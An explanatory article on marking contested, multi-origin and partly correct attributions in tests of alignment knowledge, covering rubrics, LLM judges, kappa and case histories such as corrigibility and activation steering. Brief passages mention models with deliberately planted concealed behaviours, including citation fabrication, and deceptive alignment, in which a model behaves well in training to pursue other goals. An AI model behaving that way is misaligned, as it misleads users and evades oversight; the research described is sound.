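# Grading contested, multi-origin and partly correct attributions in tests of alignment knowledge

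## What an attribution question asks and how answers are marked

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Tests of what a language model knows about this field often include questions about who originated an idea, term or method. An attribution is a statement that credits an idea, term, method or result to a person or group, often with a work, venue and date. Many attributions are easy to mark, but others are hard because experts dispute the credit, several groups reached the idea independently, or the answer mixes true and false parts. Test designers can handle these cases by setting one fixed answer per question, marking each claim separately, giving partial credit, or writing reference answers that record the disagreement.

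### What "who introduced it?" can mean

An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, even where its goals give it a reason to resist shutdown or modification. The question "Who introduced corrigibility?" has at least three well-supported answers. Robert Miles suggested the word, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had discussed the concept before it had that name, and four authors set it out in the paper *Corrigibility*.

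These answers do not conflict. They assign different credit roles, and there are six that matter for a test:

- conceiving: having the idea, whether or not anyone wrote it down
- naming: supplying the term
- publishing first: putting the idea into a public document before anyone else
- formalising: giving the idea a precise statement, usually a mathematical one
- demonstrating: showing it in an experiment or a working system
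- popularising: bringing it to a wider audience

"Introduced" fits at least the first three. An examiner should ask who coined the term if the expected answer is Miles, and who wrote the first paper on it if the expected answer is the paper. Wording the question this precisely probably removes much of the apparent disagreement about credit before marking begins.

A full attribution has five parts: the idea, the person, the work, the venue and the date. The last two can be ambiguous even when nobody disputes the credit. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced the release of *Corrigibility* on 18 October 2014 and listed the authors as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Stuart Armstrong. The formal reference is Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), because *Corrigibility* appeared that year in the workshops of AAAI, a large general AI conference. So "2014" is right for the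 release and "2015" for the workshop. Some models that know the history will fail a question that asks only for "the year".

### Keys, rubrics and judges

An answer key is the stored reference answer, or set of answers, used to mark a response. A rubric is the written set of rules for deciding the mark by comparing the response with the key. Marking can fail because of a problem in either one, even if the other is sound. For example, the key may contain the wrong name, or the rubric may have no rule for an answer that gives three authors out of four.

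The marker can be a person, a simple program or another language model. String matching often works well when the key is a single name. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models who wrote various quotations and searched the responses for the author's name and its known variants. A language model checked 1,000 of these classifications and judged 99% of them correct. Free-form answers about research ideas, such as "the MIRI people, in the shutdown paper", are harder to match, so many tests use an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers. The judge usually receives the question, the key, the response and the rubric, and returns a grade.

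Responses are usually graded correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third grade separates abstentions, in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know, from confident falsehoods, which most examiners consider worse. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the SimpleQA question set, defines the grades as follows. A correct response fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. An incorrect response contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if it hedges. A response that neither fully gives the reference answer nor contradicts it is graded not attempted.

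That last definition covers answers that are true but incomplete as well as abstentions. Later graders classify incomplete answers differently. In *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's weights, the SimpleQA grader marks an answer incorrect if it is incomplete or adds a false claim. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) has a fourth grade, partial answer, for responses that are accurate and nearly complete but at the wrong level of detail, including those with more detail than the answer key.

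Suppose the key for the first paper on corrigibility holds the four authors' names and nothing else. Read literally, the three rubrics give these marks:

| Rubric | Three of the four authors | All four, plus the correct venue | All four, plus a false venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | not attempted | correct | correct |
| *Cortex* | incorrect | correct | incorrect, if the judge knows the venue is false |
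| *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* | partial | partial | unclear |

Three rubrics give three different marks to an answer with one author missing. A false venue passes under the definitions from Wei and colleagues when the answer key lists no venue for it to contradict. Scores from tests described as using SimpleQA-style marking are therefore not necessarily comparable. The marks differ mostly on partly correct answers, which attribution questions tend to produce.

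### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of the correct items that a system finds, and precision is the share of the items it returns that are correct. Wei and colleagues score question answering with two measures that they describe as similar, but not identical, to these. The measure similar to recall is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly. The one similar to precision is the percentage of attempted questions that it answers correctly. They combine the two in an F-score, which is their harmonic mean.

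A model that gets 40 of 100 attribution questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 40, has a recall of 40%, a precision of 67% and an F-score of 50%. If it instead guesses on those 40 and gets 10 right, recall rises to 50%, precision falls to 50%, and the F-score stays at 50% despite 30 more false attributions. This is a reason to report these measures separately, as *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) does by giving accuracy, the rate of non-attempts and accuracy on attempted questions alongside the F-score. Its grader also has an "unknown" label for cases where the judge cannot tell whether the response matches the key.

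The same two measures apply to judges. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations, gave 13 language models 100 bibliographic entries, half valid and half invalid, and asked for a verdict on each. Average accuracy was 38%, where coin-flipping would give 50%. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56% by calling nearly everything invalid. It caught all 50 invalid entries but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones, so its recall on invalid entries was 100% and its precision about 53%. Recall alone would make it look like an excellent judge. (*GhostCite* labels the 100% figure "precision", but by the standard definition it is recall.)

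### Raw agreement and kappa

Attribution tests often rest on two people, or two LLM judges, reaching the same mark. Raw agreement is the percentage of cases in which they do. It can mislead when one mark is much more common than the other, because two raters who nearly always choose "correct" will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

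Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each mark. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters mark 100 attributions. Both mark 90 as correct and 2 as incorrect, and they split on the other 8, four in each direction. Raw agreement is 92%. Each rater uses "correct" 94% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. If both raters instead mark 46 as correct and 46 as incorrect, with the same 8 splits, raw agreement is still 92%, but chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.84. In the first case the raters have shown very little ability to agree on which attributions are wrong, which is usually what the examiner needs to know.

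Real data on disputed credit show the same pattern. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put questions about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries to eleven models in twelve languages, and had two LLM judges code the answers. The judges agreed 98.4% of the time on which claimants an answer named, with a kappa of 0.95. They agreed 97.0% of the time on whether an answer presented one claimant as settled fact and left out every rival, but kappa was only 0.60 because just 4.6% of answers did this. When they rated answers on a three-level scale (one claimant as settled fact, a main claimant with rivals acknowledged, or credit left open), they agreed 79.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. Raw agreement on the last two tasks differed by 18 points, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was nearly the same.

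Neither number measures whether the judges are right, because two judges that learned the same popular error will agree on it. Guey and colleagues say the most important next step for their study is to check against human coders.

### Three kinds of hard case

A contested attribution is one where informed people disagree about who deserves credit. For example, Americans usually credit Alexander Graham Bell with the telephone, while Italians point to Antonio Meucci, whose claim the US House of Representatives honoured in 2002. If the answer key lists only "Bell", a model that answers "Meucci" loses the mark because of the examiner's choice, and improving how the judge reads responses won't fix that. The examiner must either record the dispute in the key or drop the question.

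A multi-origin idea is one that two or more people or groups reached independently. The sociologist Robert Merton called this multiple discovery and thought it was normal in science. For example, historians now generally accept that Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus independently. The answer key for a multi-origin idea needs several entries and a rule on whether the model must give every name or just one to earn the mark. The rule depends on the question. "Name someone who independently developed calculus" requires only one name, but "Who developed calculus?" may require both.

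A partly correct attribution contains both right and wrong details, such as the right four authors and paper but the wrong conference. The answer key may be entirely sound, so the rubric has to specify whether to fail the whole answer, mark each part separately or award a fraction of the marks.

Using the wrong remedy causes marking errors. Giving "Meucci" half a mark treats the answer as half false, though many informed people would defend it. Listing Bell and Meucci as equally acceptable entries implies that they share the credit, which partisans on both sides would deny. Adding alternative entries to the key doesn't help with a response that has a wrong date. If a response credits a multi-origin idea to one of its originators but gives the wrong year, marking it requires both a longer key and a rubric for mixed answers.

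### Tests of attribution in alignment

As of early December 2026, no published benchmark appears to test who originated what in the alignment literature under a stated rubric.

The nearest thing is a pair of rubrics in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies how to detect behaviours that a model normally conceals. Some of its test models come from *AuditBench* (2026), a suite of models with deliberately planted behaviours, one of which is inventing citations. For one rubric, the prompt supplies the record of a 2001 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and asks for a sentence introducing it. The judge flags any response that confidently adds a wrong author, but does not flag a correct subset of the authors, an expression of uncertainty or a refusal. Since the right name is in the prompt, a pass shows only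 that the model copied it faithfully. The other rubric runs from 0 for real citations or honest admissions, through 50 for a mixture, to 100 for confident fabrication. The judge has no answer key and relies on its own knowledge of the literature. It is also told to treat invented-sounding titles with generic author lists as fabrications, so a real but obscure forum post could easily be marked as fabricated.

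Other alignment tests measure different things. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes 4,174 questions, built from AI-safety documents and a textbook, that each ask the model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) collects expert ratings of critiques, some on AI safety, for qualities such as strength and clarity. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton compared models with experienced researchers on 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. Alignment researchers have also run informal probes for memorisation, which give a model a paper's title and count the author surnames it recalls. A model can score a point on these probes by guessing a common surname such as Li or Wang.

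The *alignment-research-dataset*, a public collection of alignment texts, has fields for title, authors, source and publication date. These are enough to build an answer key for questions about who wrote a document, but not for questions about who first had an idea or who named it.

Evidence on how to mark alignment attributions therefore has to come from general factual questions, citation checking and tests of research judgement, and each has limits. Wei and colleagues kept only questions with a single, indisputable answer, which excludes contested credit, and each quotation in the test by Berman and colleagues has exactly one true author. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) scores title, authors, venue, year and identifier separately for computer science references, and finds that authors are the least accurate field in every model. But a citation check establishes who wrote a paper,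 not whether the paper deserves credit for an idea. The disputes in Guey and colleagues are genuine, but they concern famous inventions with peer-reviewed histories, whereas alignment ideas often started in blog posts and conversations. Experts comparing research proposals, as in *TASTE*, are judging quality, and they may well agree at a different rate about matters of record.

If a rubric has no rule for a missing co-author, that gap will be there in any subject. Error rates and agreement figures carry over less well. A kappa of 0.95 for spotting Marconi's name in an answer is weak evidence that agreement would be similarly high for answers about who first described a given failure of reward learning.

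## Why credit in alignment research is often hard to assign

Much of the early alignment literature circulated as forum posts, draft reports and Facebook threads before anyone wrote a formal paper, so the evidence about who did what is scattered, and some of it exists only in people's memories. In a few documented cases, people agreed on the facts once they separated the credit roles. In other cases, the facts are missing or people disagree about whether two ideas are the same.

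### A correction about corrigibility

Corrigibility is the easiest case, because the people involved sorted out the credit in public. A forum writer credited Robert Miles with coining the term and the paper *Corrigibility* with introducing it to the field. One reader doubted Miles's role at first, but accepted that he had invented the word after seeing the Facebook comment in which he suggested it. The reader still asked for a change, because "coined by Robert Miles" could suggest that Miles also had the idea. The writer revised the sentence to describe corrigibility as a name that Miles suggested for concepts already under discussion at MIRI.

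The original sentence was true, so the correction only changed the emphasis. The main evidence was a Facebook comment, but the post's author relied instead on a later post by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. That second-hand source turned out to be right. An examiner who built an answer key from papers' author lists would have missed Miles entirely.

### Who named "AI alignment"

Credit for the field's name is much harder to assign. Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. But someone who later asked Russell about it at an event reported that he denied coining the name of the problem. Bensinger is relying on memory and the denial is second-hand, so neither account should carry much weight alone.

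Dated documents help narrow down the origin of the term "aligned AI". MIRI's drafts of its research agenda used the older term "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and "aligned AI" by 20 November. Before the switch, the drafts already contained phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers". That November, Russell (2014) responded to an online discussion about the risks of AI in *Of myths and moonshine*. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford reproduced much of the response, in which Russell calls for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values" and says researchers will need to solve "the value alignment problem". MIRI released its agenda on 23 December. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) quotes the agenda's definition of "aligned", a label for AI that is more intelligent than people and can be trusted to pursue good ends.

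These dates fit at least three explanations. Russell may have suggested the word privately, as Bensinger remembers. MIRI may have taken it from Russell's essay, which is roughly the researcher davidad's account in the forum thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. Or MIRI may have extended wording that its own staff already used. The drafts don't show which of these happened, because the essay and the change of wording came within weeks of each other.

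The recollection and the denial may not conflict. Bensinger adds that MIRI chose "AI alignment" over "value alignment" because it didn't want people to equate learning human values with the whole problem. *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015), a reference page begun in March 2015 and last updated in January 2017, uses its title for the entire research topic. It credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem" for what it calls the primary subproblem, aligning an AI's preferences with human ones. So Russell may have supplied "value alignment", MIRI may have shortened and broadened it, and Russell could then truthfully deny having coined "AI alignment". This is probably the best reading of the evidence, though it assumes that Russell and the questioner had "AI alignment" in mind.

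Even "value alignment" has a predecessor. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* mentions a 2002 conference paper on the subject by Shapiro and Shachter, which had only 18 citations when davidad looked. It may or may not have influenced Russell. The person who reported Russell's denial traced the idea of the problem back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in the 1960s.

The popularisation of the term has a separate history. On davidad's account, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015 and Christiano used it in 2016, but it became popular in 2018, when Rohin Shah used it for a newsletter and the Alignment Forum took it as its name. Russell meanwhile moved on to "provably beneficial AI" and "the problem of control". Davidad concludes that nearly all current use descends at least partly from MIRI. The meaning also shifted. Yudkowsky's page uses the term for whatever is needed for advanced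 AI to produce good outcomes, whereas Christiano later used it for the narrower job of getting a system to try to do what people want. A question about who introduced "the concept of AI alignment" may therefore have a different answer for each meaning.

The agenda that put "aligned" into print is also awkward to cite. MIRI's *Revisions* dates the first version to December 2014, an edited version to June 2015 and a third to July 2016. For the third version, MIRI changed the title from *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* to *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* to distinguish it from a newer agenda. The anthology containing the paper came out in May 2017. One author appears as Benja Fallenstein on the first two versions and Benya Fallenstein on the third. A model's answer of "*Agent Foundations*, 2017" may therefore refer to the same work as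 an answer key's "*Aligning Superintelligence*, 2014", which is a reason for keys to accept several versions of a paper.

### Several routes to activation steering

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. It leaves the trained weights alone. Activation Addition is one of the simplest versions. The user picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Love" and "Hate", runs the model on each, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The difference between them is called a steering vector. The user then scales this vector and adds it to the activations at the same layer while the model processes some other prompt:

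$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + c\,(\mathbf{h}_+ - \mathbf{h}_-)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the original activation, $\mathbf{h}_+$ and $\mathbf{h}_-$ are the activations for the two contrasting prompts, and $c$ sets the strength. In an example from *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), a model that normally continues "I hate you because" with an insult declares love instead when the vector is present.

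The inventors of this method don't claim to have started the field. Turner and colleagues say they introduce "activation engineering" by unifying past work, and they discuss that work in some detail. Dathathri and colleagues perturbed activations in 2020, and Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors in 2022. Kenneth Li and colleagues published Inference-Time Intervention, which steers models towards truthful answers, in 2023. The methods differ mainly in how they find the change to make:

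| Work | How it finds the change | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Dathathri and colleagues, 2020 | a separate classifier guides changes to the activations | one classifier for each attribute |
| Subramani and colleagues, 2022 | gradient descent, a step-by-step numerical search, finds the vector | a new search for each vector |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | simple classifiers find the parts of the model whose activations differ between true and false statements | dozens of examples |
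| Turner and colleagues, 2023 | subtraction of the activations for one prompt from those for another | as few as two prompts |

Who introduced activation steering depends on how the term is defined. If it means changing activations to control output, Dathathri and colleagues were doing it by 2020. If it means adding a steering vector to a language model, the better claim belongs to Subramani and colleagues, whom Turner and colleagues cite when they first use the term "steering vector". If it means computing the vector directly from contrasting activations, without a search, the candidates are Li's group and Turner's. Before any of this work, researchers had used the same underlying arithmetic to steer image generators, for example by shifting their internal variables along a direction that corresponded to smiling. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of interpretability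 research, cites both Subramani and Turner for steering vectors and connects these vectors to earlier work on analogies between word representations.

Turner and colleagues write that Li's group developed its similar method independently. This is only one team's account, but it is more believable than a claim of priority would be because it credits a rival. The dates also fit. Turner's group posted its results on a forum in May 2023, the Inference-Time Intervention paper appeared in June, and the Activation Addition paper followed in August. Activation Addition therefore came first if an examiner counts forum posts as publication, and second if only papers count. Neither choice is obviously wrong, though ignoring forum posts would be odd in a field that does so much of its work on forums.

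*Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) originally had six authors. According to a record of the paper kept by Gavin Leech, one of the six, the version for ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, has a new title and adds Juan J. Vazquez as an author. So a bibliography entry with six authors and one with seven can both be correct, even if their titles differ.

The claims changed as well. One version with the new title reported state-of-the-art results in reducing toxic text and turning negative sentiment positive. In the ICLR version, Turner and colleagues say the method does not achieve the state of the art. On one standard set of prompts, it reduced toxicity by 20% compared with an unsteered model, while the best method tested reduced it by 29%. Anyone asking who showed that steering outperforms competing methods would therefore get a different answer from each version.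 Leech's record describes the method as "the first?" (his question mark) alignment method that needs no training data or gradient descent.

This leaves several defensible dates. May 2023 is right for the forum post and August 2023 for the first paper, while someone citing the retitled version might reasonably give 2025. Leech's record lists the work as a preprint, so an answer key should not name a conference as the venue just because one version was prepared for it.

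### Renamed ideas in interpretability research

Researchers broadly agree on which work on steering is related, but they often disagree about this in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In 2023, the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper argued that the part of the field motivated by AI safety was too isolated from the rest and kept renaming and repeating others' work.

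Casper's most detailed example concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues called such neurons "polysemantic" and used "superposition" for the way networks mix features together. Casper pointed out that Bengio and colleagues had studied "entangled" representations in 2012, and that "entangled" was the more standard term in deep learning by 2020. Arora and colleagues had also used "polysemous" and "superposition" in 2016 work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model. Casper conceded that later work from Olah's circle discussed this literature much more thoroughly, and that some details of the history might be wrong.

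The other charges relied more on analogy. Casper argued that reverse-engineering a network into a readable algorithm is much like program synthesis, which means automatically writing programs to meet a specification. Casper also argued that detecting deceptive models is nearly the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. The last charge concerned contrast-consistent search, a method that uses a model's activations to predict when it will say something false. Casper argued that it is better described as contrastive probing and that its paper should have addressed the existing literature on probes.

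Some readers agreed and added examples. One suggested that causal scrubbing, a way to test explanations of a network, overlapped with research on causal abstraction by Geiger, Icard and Potts. Among those who objected, one thought program synthesis might be relevant but that it was far too strong to call the safety work a "renaming" of it. Another replied that deception is a fuzzier target than a trojan, because what counts as deception depends on our standards for the model's reasoning, and a deceptive model may not behave very differently from an honest one. A third thought reinventing and reframing ideas was valuable in itself, and Casper asked for the argument behind that.

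Such claims can weaken when challenged. In one exchange in the comments, a reader had apparently suggested that academic work on causality already covered finite factored sets, a mathematical framework from the alignment community. When asked where, the reader replied that the two were distinct approaches to the same question, which is a much weaker claim and takes no credit away from anyone.

Casper's case seems strong on citation and vocabulary, which publication dates can settle. It seems weaker where it depends on two problems being "almost identical", because dates can't show whether superposition in word embeddings is the same idea as superposition in the neurons of an image model. Anyone who writes a test question about who first described superposition has already assumed an answer to this, probably without noticing.

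The term "mechanistic interpretability" has a similar problem, even though its coinage is fairly clear. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah coined it and that it first appeared publicly in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020. Olah has confirmed that the term was meant to distinguish the study of circuits inside a network from saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to the output. Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition in 2021. So 2020 is a good answer for the coinage and 2021 for the definition.

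What the term refers to is less clear. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses:

- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network
- any research that describes a model's internals
- any research by the community that grew up around Olah's work
- all interpretability research, especially on language models

Olah is a safe answer to "Who coined the term?" but, under most of these definitions, a poor answer to "Who started mechanistic interpretability?" Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the approach was new in computer vision, where it began, but that practitioners who moved to language models were continuing work that natural language processing researchers had pursued for years. On this account, the same method can be original in one field and derivative in another, so a question about who introduced it needs to specify the field.

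Saphra and Wiegreffe have published in the older community, so they have some stake in the argument, although they thank Olah and other leading figures from the newer community for discussing the paper with them. In one of their easily checked examples, Neel Nanda's popular guide to the field attributed activation patching to a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues. The technique copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes, and Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both applied it to neural networks in 2020.

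Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials and guides often begin their literature review in 2021 or 2022. An examiner who relies on these guides to write an answer key will tend to credit the people who brought an idea into the alignment community rather than those who had it first. A model trained on the same guides will tend to make the same mistake, and the examiner will mark its answer correct.

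### First statement or working demonstration

These difficulties are not unique to alignment. Merton regarded multiple discovery as normal. He argued in 1961 that many discoveries that appear to have a single author would also have been made by others if they had not stopped work when they saw the result in print. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed, partly as a joke, that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He called this "Stigler's law" and credited it to Merton so that the law would apply to itself. The law is too strong if taken literally, but it is a useful warning that the name attached to an idea is weak evidence of who had it first.

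People can also agree on every date and still disagree about what earns credit. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Yann LeCun, both pioneers of neural networks, have argued about this for years. Analytics India Magazine quotes LeCun's complaint that Schmidhuber wants whoever has "the germ of an idea" to get the credit for everything that follows. Schmidhuber replies that facts, such as the time stamps on publications and patents, settle priority in science, and that Einstein did not build GPS. Schmidhuber thinks someone who popularises an invention deserves credit for popularising it, but the inventor should keep the credit for inventing it.

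Schmidhuber defends giving credit to whoever first published an idea. The obvious alternative is to credit whoever first made it work. In his remark, LeCun rejects Schmidhuber's standard, at least in its expansive form, but doesn't propose the alternative.

People sometimes disagree about whether an earlier system was the same invention, rather than about which of the two standards to apply. A strict rule about dates doesn't help until that is settled. This question divided Casper and his critics, and it also arises with two of Schmidhuber's claims. In 2016 he said that his earlier work was very similar to generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow had introduced and which train two networks against each other. Analytics India Magazine reports that the community largely sided with Goodfellow. Schmidhuber also says that a system he published in the early 1990s is equivalent, apart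 from normalisation, to one type of transformer, the design behind today's language models.

In alignment, the choice of standard can matter a lot, because people often described a problem before any system existed that could show it. In a 2019 paper, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors described deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Relevant experiments with language models came years afterwards. The 2019 paper has a strong claim to credit under a first-statement standard, but under a working-demonstration standard the credit goes to the experimenters. The demonstration standard is even more awkward to apply to corrigibility, because *Corrigibility* examined proposed solutions and found none that fully worked. There was nothing to demonstrate, but the paper still deserves credit for stating the problem.

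The standard matters less for steering methods because each group in the table published experiments along with its idea. An examiner can usually avoid ambiguity by asking who "first described" or "first demonstrated" something rather than who "invented" it, since "invented" could mean either.

### Three answers to mark

Three invented answers show what a marker has to deal with:

- (A) "Activation addition was introduced by Alexander Turner and co-authors at NeurIPS 2022."
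- (B) "Kenneth Li and co-authors invented activation steering."
- (C) "Stuart Russell coined 'AI alignment' in 2014."

Answer A is partly correct because it names the right people but gives the wrong venue and year. Turner was the first author, with five co-authors on the original version, and Turner and colleagues did introduce the technique under the name Activation Addition. Several dates for it are defensible, but 2022 is not, since the forum post and the first paper both date from 2023. The work is also a preprint, not a paper from NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference.

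Answer B names real contributors but overstates what they did. Li and colleagues published Inference-Time Intervention in 2023, and Turner and colleagues accept that Li's group developed it independently. But Dathathri and colleagues had perturbed activations in 2020, and Subramani and colleagues had extracted steering vectors from a language model in 2022, so B is false as a claim that Li's group invented activation steering in general. If "activation steering" means only the kind that computes a vector directly from contrasting activations, Li's group is one of two independent originators, and B is incomplete because it leaves out Turner's.

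Answer C is stronger than the evidence supports. Russell used "value alignment problem" publicly in November 2014, and Yudkowsky credits him with coining that phrase. Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested the term to MIRI the same year. However, there is a second-hand report that Russell denied coining the name, and Bensinger also says that MIRI chose "AI alignment" instead of "value alignment". No dated document establishes who first used the exact phrase "AI alignment". The year in C is better supported than the name, since MIRI's drafts and Russell's essay both date from 2014, although the 2002 paper by Shapiro and Shachter complicates this if "value alignment" counts as the same term. Informed people could defend C or reject it, so C is a contested attribution.

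## The case for one answer key and all-or-nothing marks

The simplest way to handle disputed credit is to keep it out of the test. On this view, an examiner asks only questions with one indisputable answer, uses that answer as the key, and gives full marks or none. The examiner resolves any difficulty over crediting Miles, Russell or Turner's group while choosing the questions, so the marker doesn't have to.

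The best argument for one answer key and all-or-nothing marks is that examiners need to know whether a wrong answer is the model's mistake or the test's. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) wanted benchmarks in which every wrong answer is a failure of the model and not a fault in the question. They rechecked samples from fifteen older benchmarks and found that, in most of them, faulty questions and keys explained more than half of the apparent model failures. If an attribution test has the same problem, a model that scores 90 out of 100 may have made ten mistakes or only four, and nobody can tell which without rechecking the keys.

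Faulty items also distort rankings. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) identifies items with no stable best answer, including some whose answer depends on a convention. These may be usable as training data, where noise averages out over many examples, but they make poor test items because rankings are calculated as if every label were true. A question about the year of *Corrigibility* is such an item, because the paper was released in 2014 but appeared at a workshop in 2015.

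Marking also takes little effort, because a judge comparing a short answer with a short key has little to interpret. Most of the work is in writing the questions. For *SEALQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) spent over an hour on each one, and six researchers needed eight months to produce 254 questions. This work happens only once, and everyone who runs the test afterwards benefits.

### How SimpleQA selected its questions

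SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, is still a clear example of the one-key approach. Wei and colleagues asked hired workers, whom they call AI trainers, to write short questions and link each answer to a supporting page. Each question had to specify what kind of answer was required. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be answered with a city or a law firm, so trainers had to ask "which city" or "which company". They also had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". The answer could not change over time, and at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models had to be wrong, which kept out easy questions.

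A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. A question remained only if the two answers matched, the second trainer agreed that it had a single, lasting answer, and the trainers' sources came from at least two websites. This left 4,326 questions.

As a final check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the surviving questions, and an automatic grader judged that 94.4% of these answers matched the key. Wei and colleagues read the other 56 by hand:

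| Reason for the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader wrongly rejected a good answer | 15 |
| The third trainer answered incompletely | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted the source they cited | 6 |
| The question or key had a real fault | 28 |

The last row is 2.8% of the sample, so OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) estimates the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. In some of the faulty cases, reputable sources disagreed, for example about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Others had two right answers, such as a question about when an exhibition had shown John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, which was shown in both 2014 and 2015.

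An error rate of 3% is low enough for comparing models whose scores differ by ten points or more. But the check only measures whether people who search the web reach the same answer. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions, so trainers could easily agree because they had read the same page. Requiring agreement removes the disputes that trainers notice, but in alignment, two trainers who both relied on the popular guide that credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues would agree on a wrong key.

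Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own method. They inspected a question by hand only if at least one of several models got it wrong, so they could miss an ambiguous question if every model's answer happened to match the key.

### What SimpleQA Verified changed

In 2025 Google released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions drawn from the original. Google removed near-duplicates and ambiguous questions, balanced the topics, resolved conflicts between sources and corrected faulty keys. It also rewrote many numerical keys as ranges. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served on certain missions in 2019. The original key was 8,282, and the grader rejected an answer of 8,333. Under the new key, any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 is correct. Answers are still either right or wrong, but the key now specifies the allowed error.

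Google also changed two marking rules. The grader now considers only the part of a response that directly answers the question, and ignores anything else that does not contradict the key. A response that lists several candidates is correct if it gives the right one as its final answer, and counts as not attempted if it never chooses one. The original grader would have marked some of these lists incorrect.

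One-key scores are comparable within a version of a test, but not necessarily between versions. The revisions hardly changed the average score across thirteen models, because Google deliberately kept hard questions while removing bad ones. But with the same grader on both question sets, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4 points of F-score and o4-mini gained 2.9.

Scores also depend on how willing a model is to guess. The research organisation Epoch AI reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that, when given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that there was no penalty for being wrong and that they should give their best guess. Refusals fell from 15% on average to under 1% in the models it retested, and it retired the older scores. This instruction is sensible when every question has one answer,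 but it would be a bad one for contested credit, where declining to name a single person may be the most accurate response.

### When the key leaves out a genuine originator

In the original SimpleQA rules, Wei and colleagues allow a response to hedge or guess, but it must give the whole key and contain "no incorrect information or contradictions". In one of their examples, the key is "Malia and Sasha", for Barack Obama's children, and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect. In another, the key is a footballer who scored in a particular match, and a response that also names a teammate who did not score is incorrect.

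Suppose an examiner asks who first steered language models with a vector computed directly from contrasting activations, and the key lists only Turner and colleagues. One model answers "Turner's group". Another answers "Turner's group and, independently, Kenneth Li's group". The second answer is better, since Turner and colleagues accept that Li's group worked independently. But the judge is given only the question, the key and the response, which don't distinguish Li from Susan. It will probably mark the second answer incorrect unless it happens to have learned the history, while the first, less complete answer gets full marks.

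The revised rules make the grade less predictable. A judge could treat Li's name as harmless extra information and mark the answer correct. It could equally treat the two groups as rival candidates and mark the answer not attempted, because the response doesn't say which is right.

If Li is added to the key, the fuller answer is safe, but the shorter one may be marked incorrect. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, "Malia" alone is incorrect when the key has both daughters, although their written definition counts a true but incomplete answer as not attempted. Defenders of the one-key view would reply that a question with two answers should never have been in the test. That is consistent, but it makes the approach depend entirely on the examiner knowing every genuine originator in advance.

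### The product rule for citations

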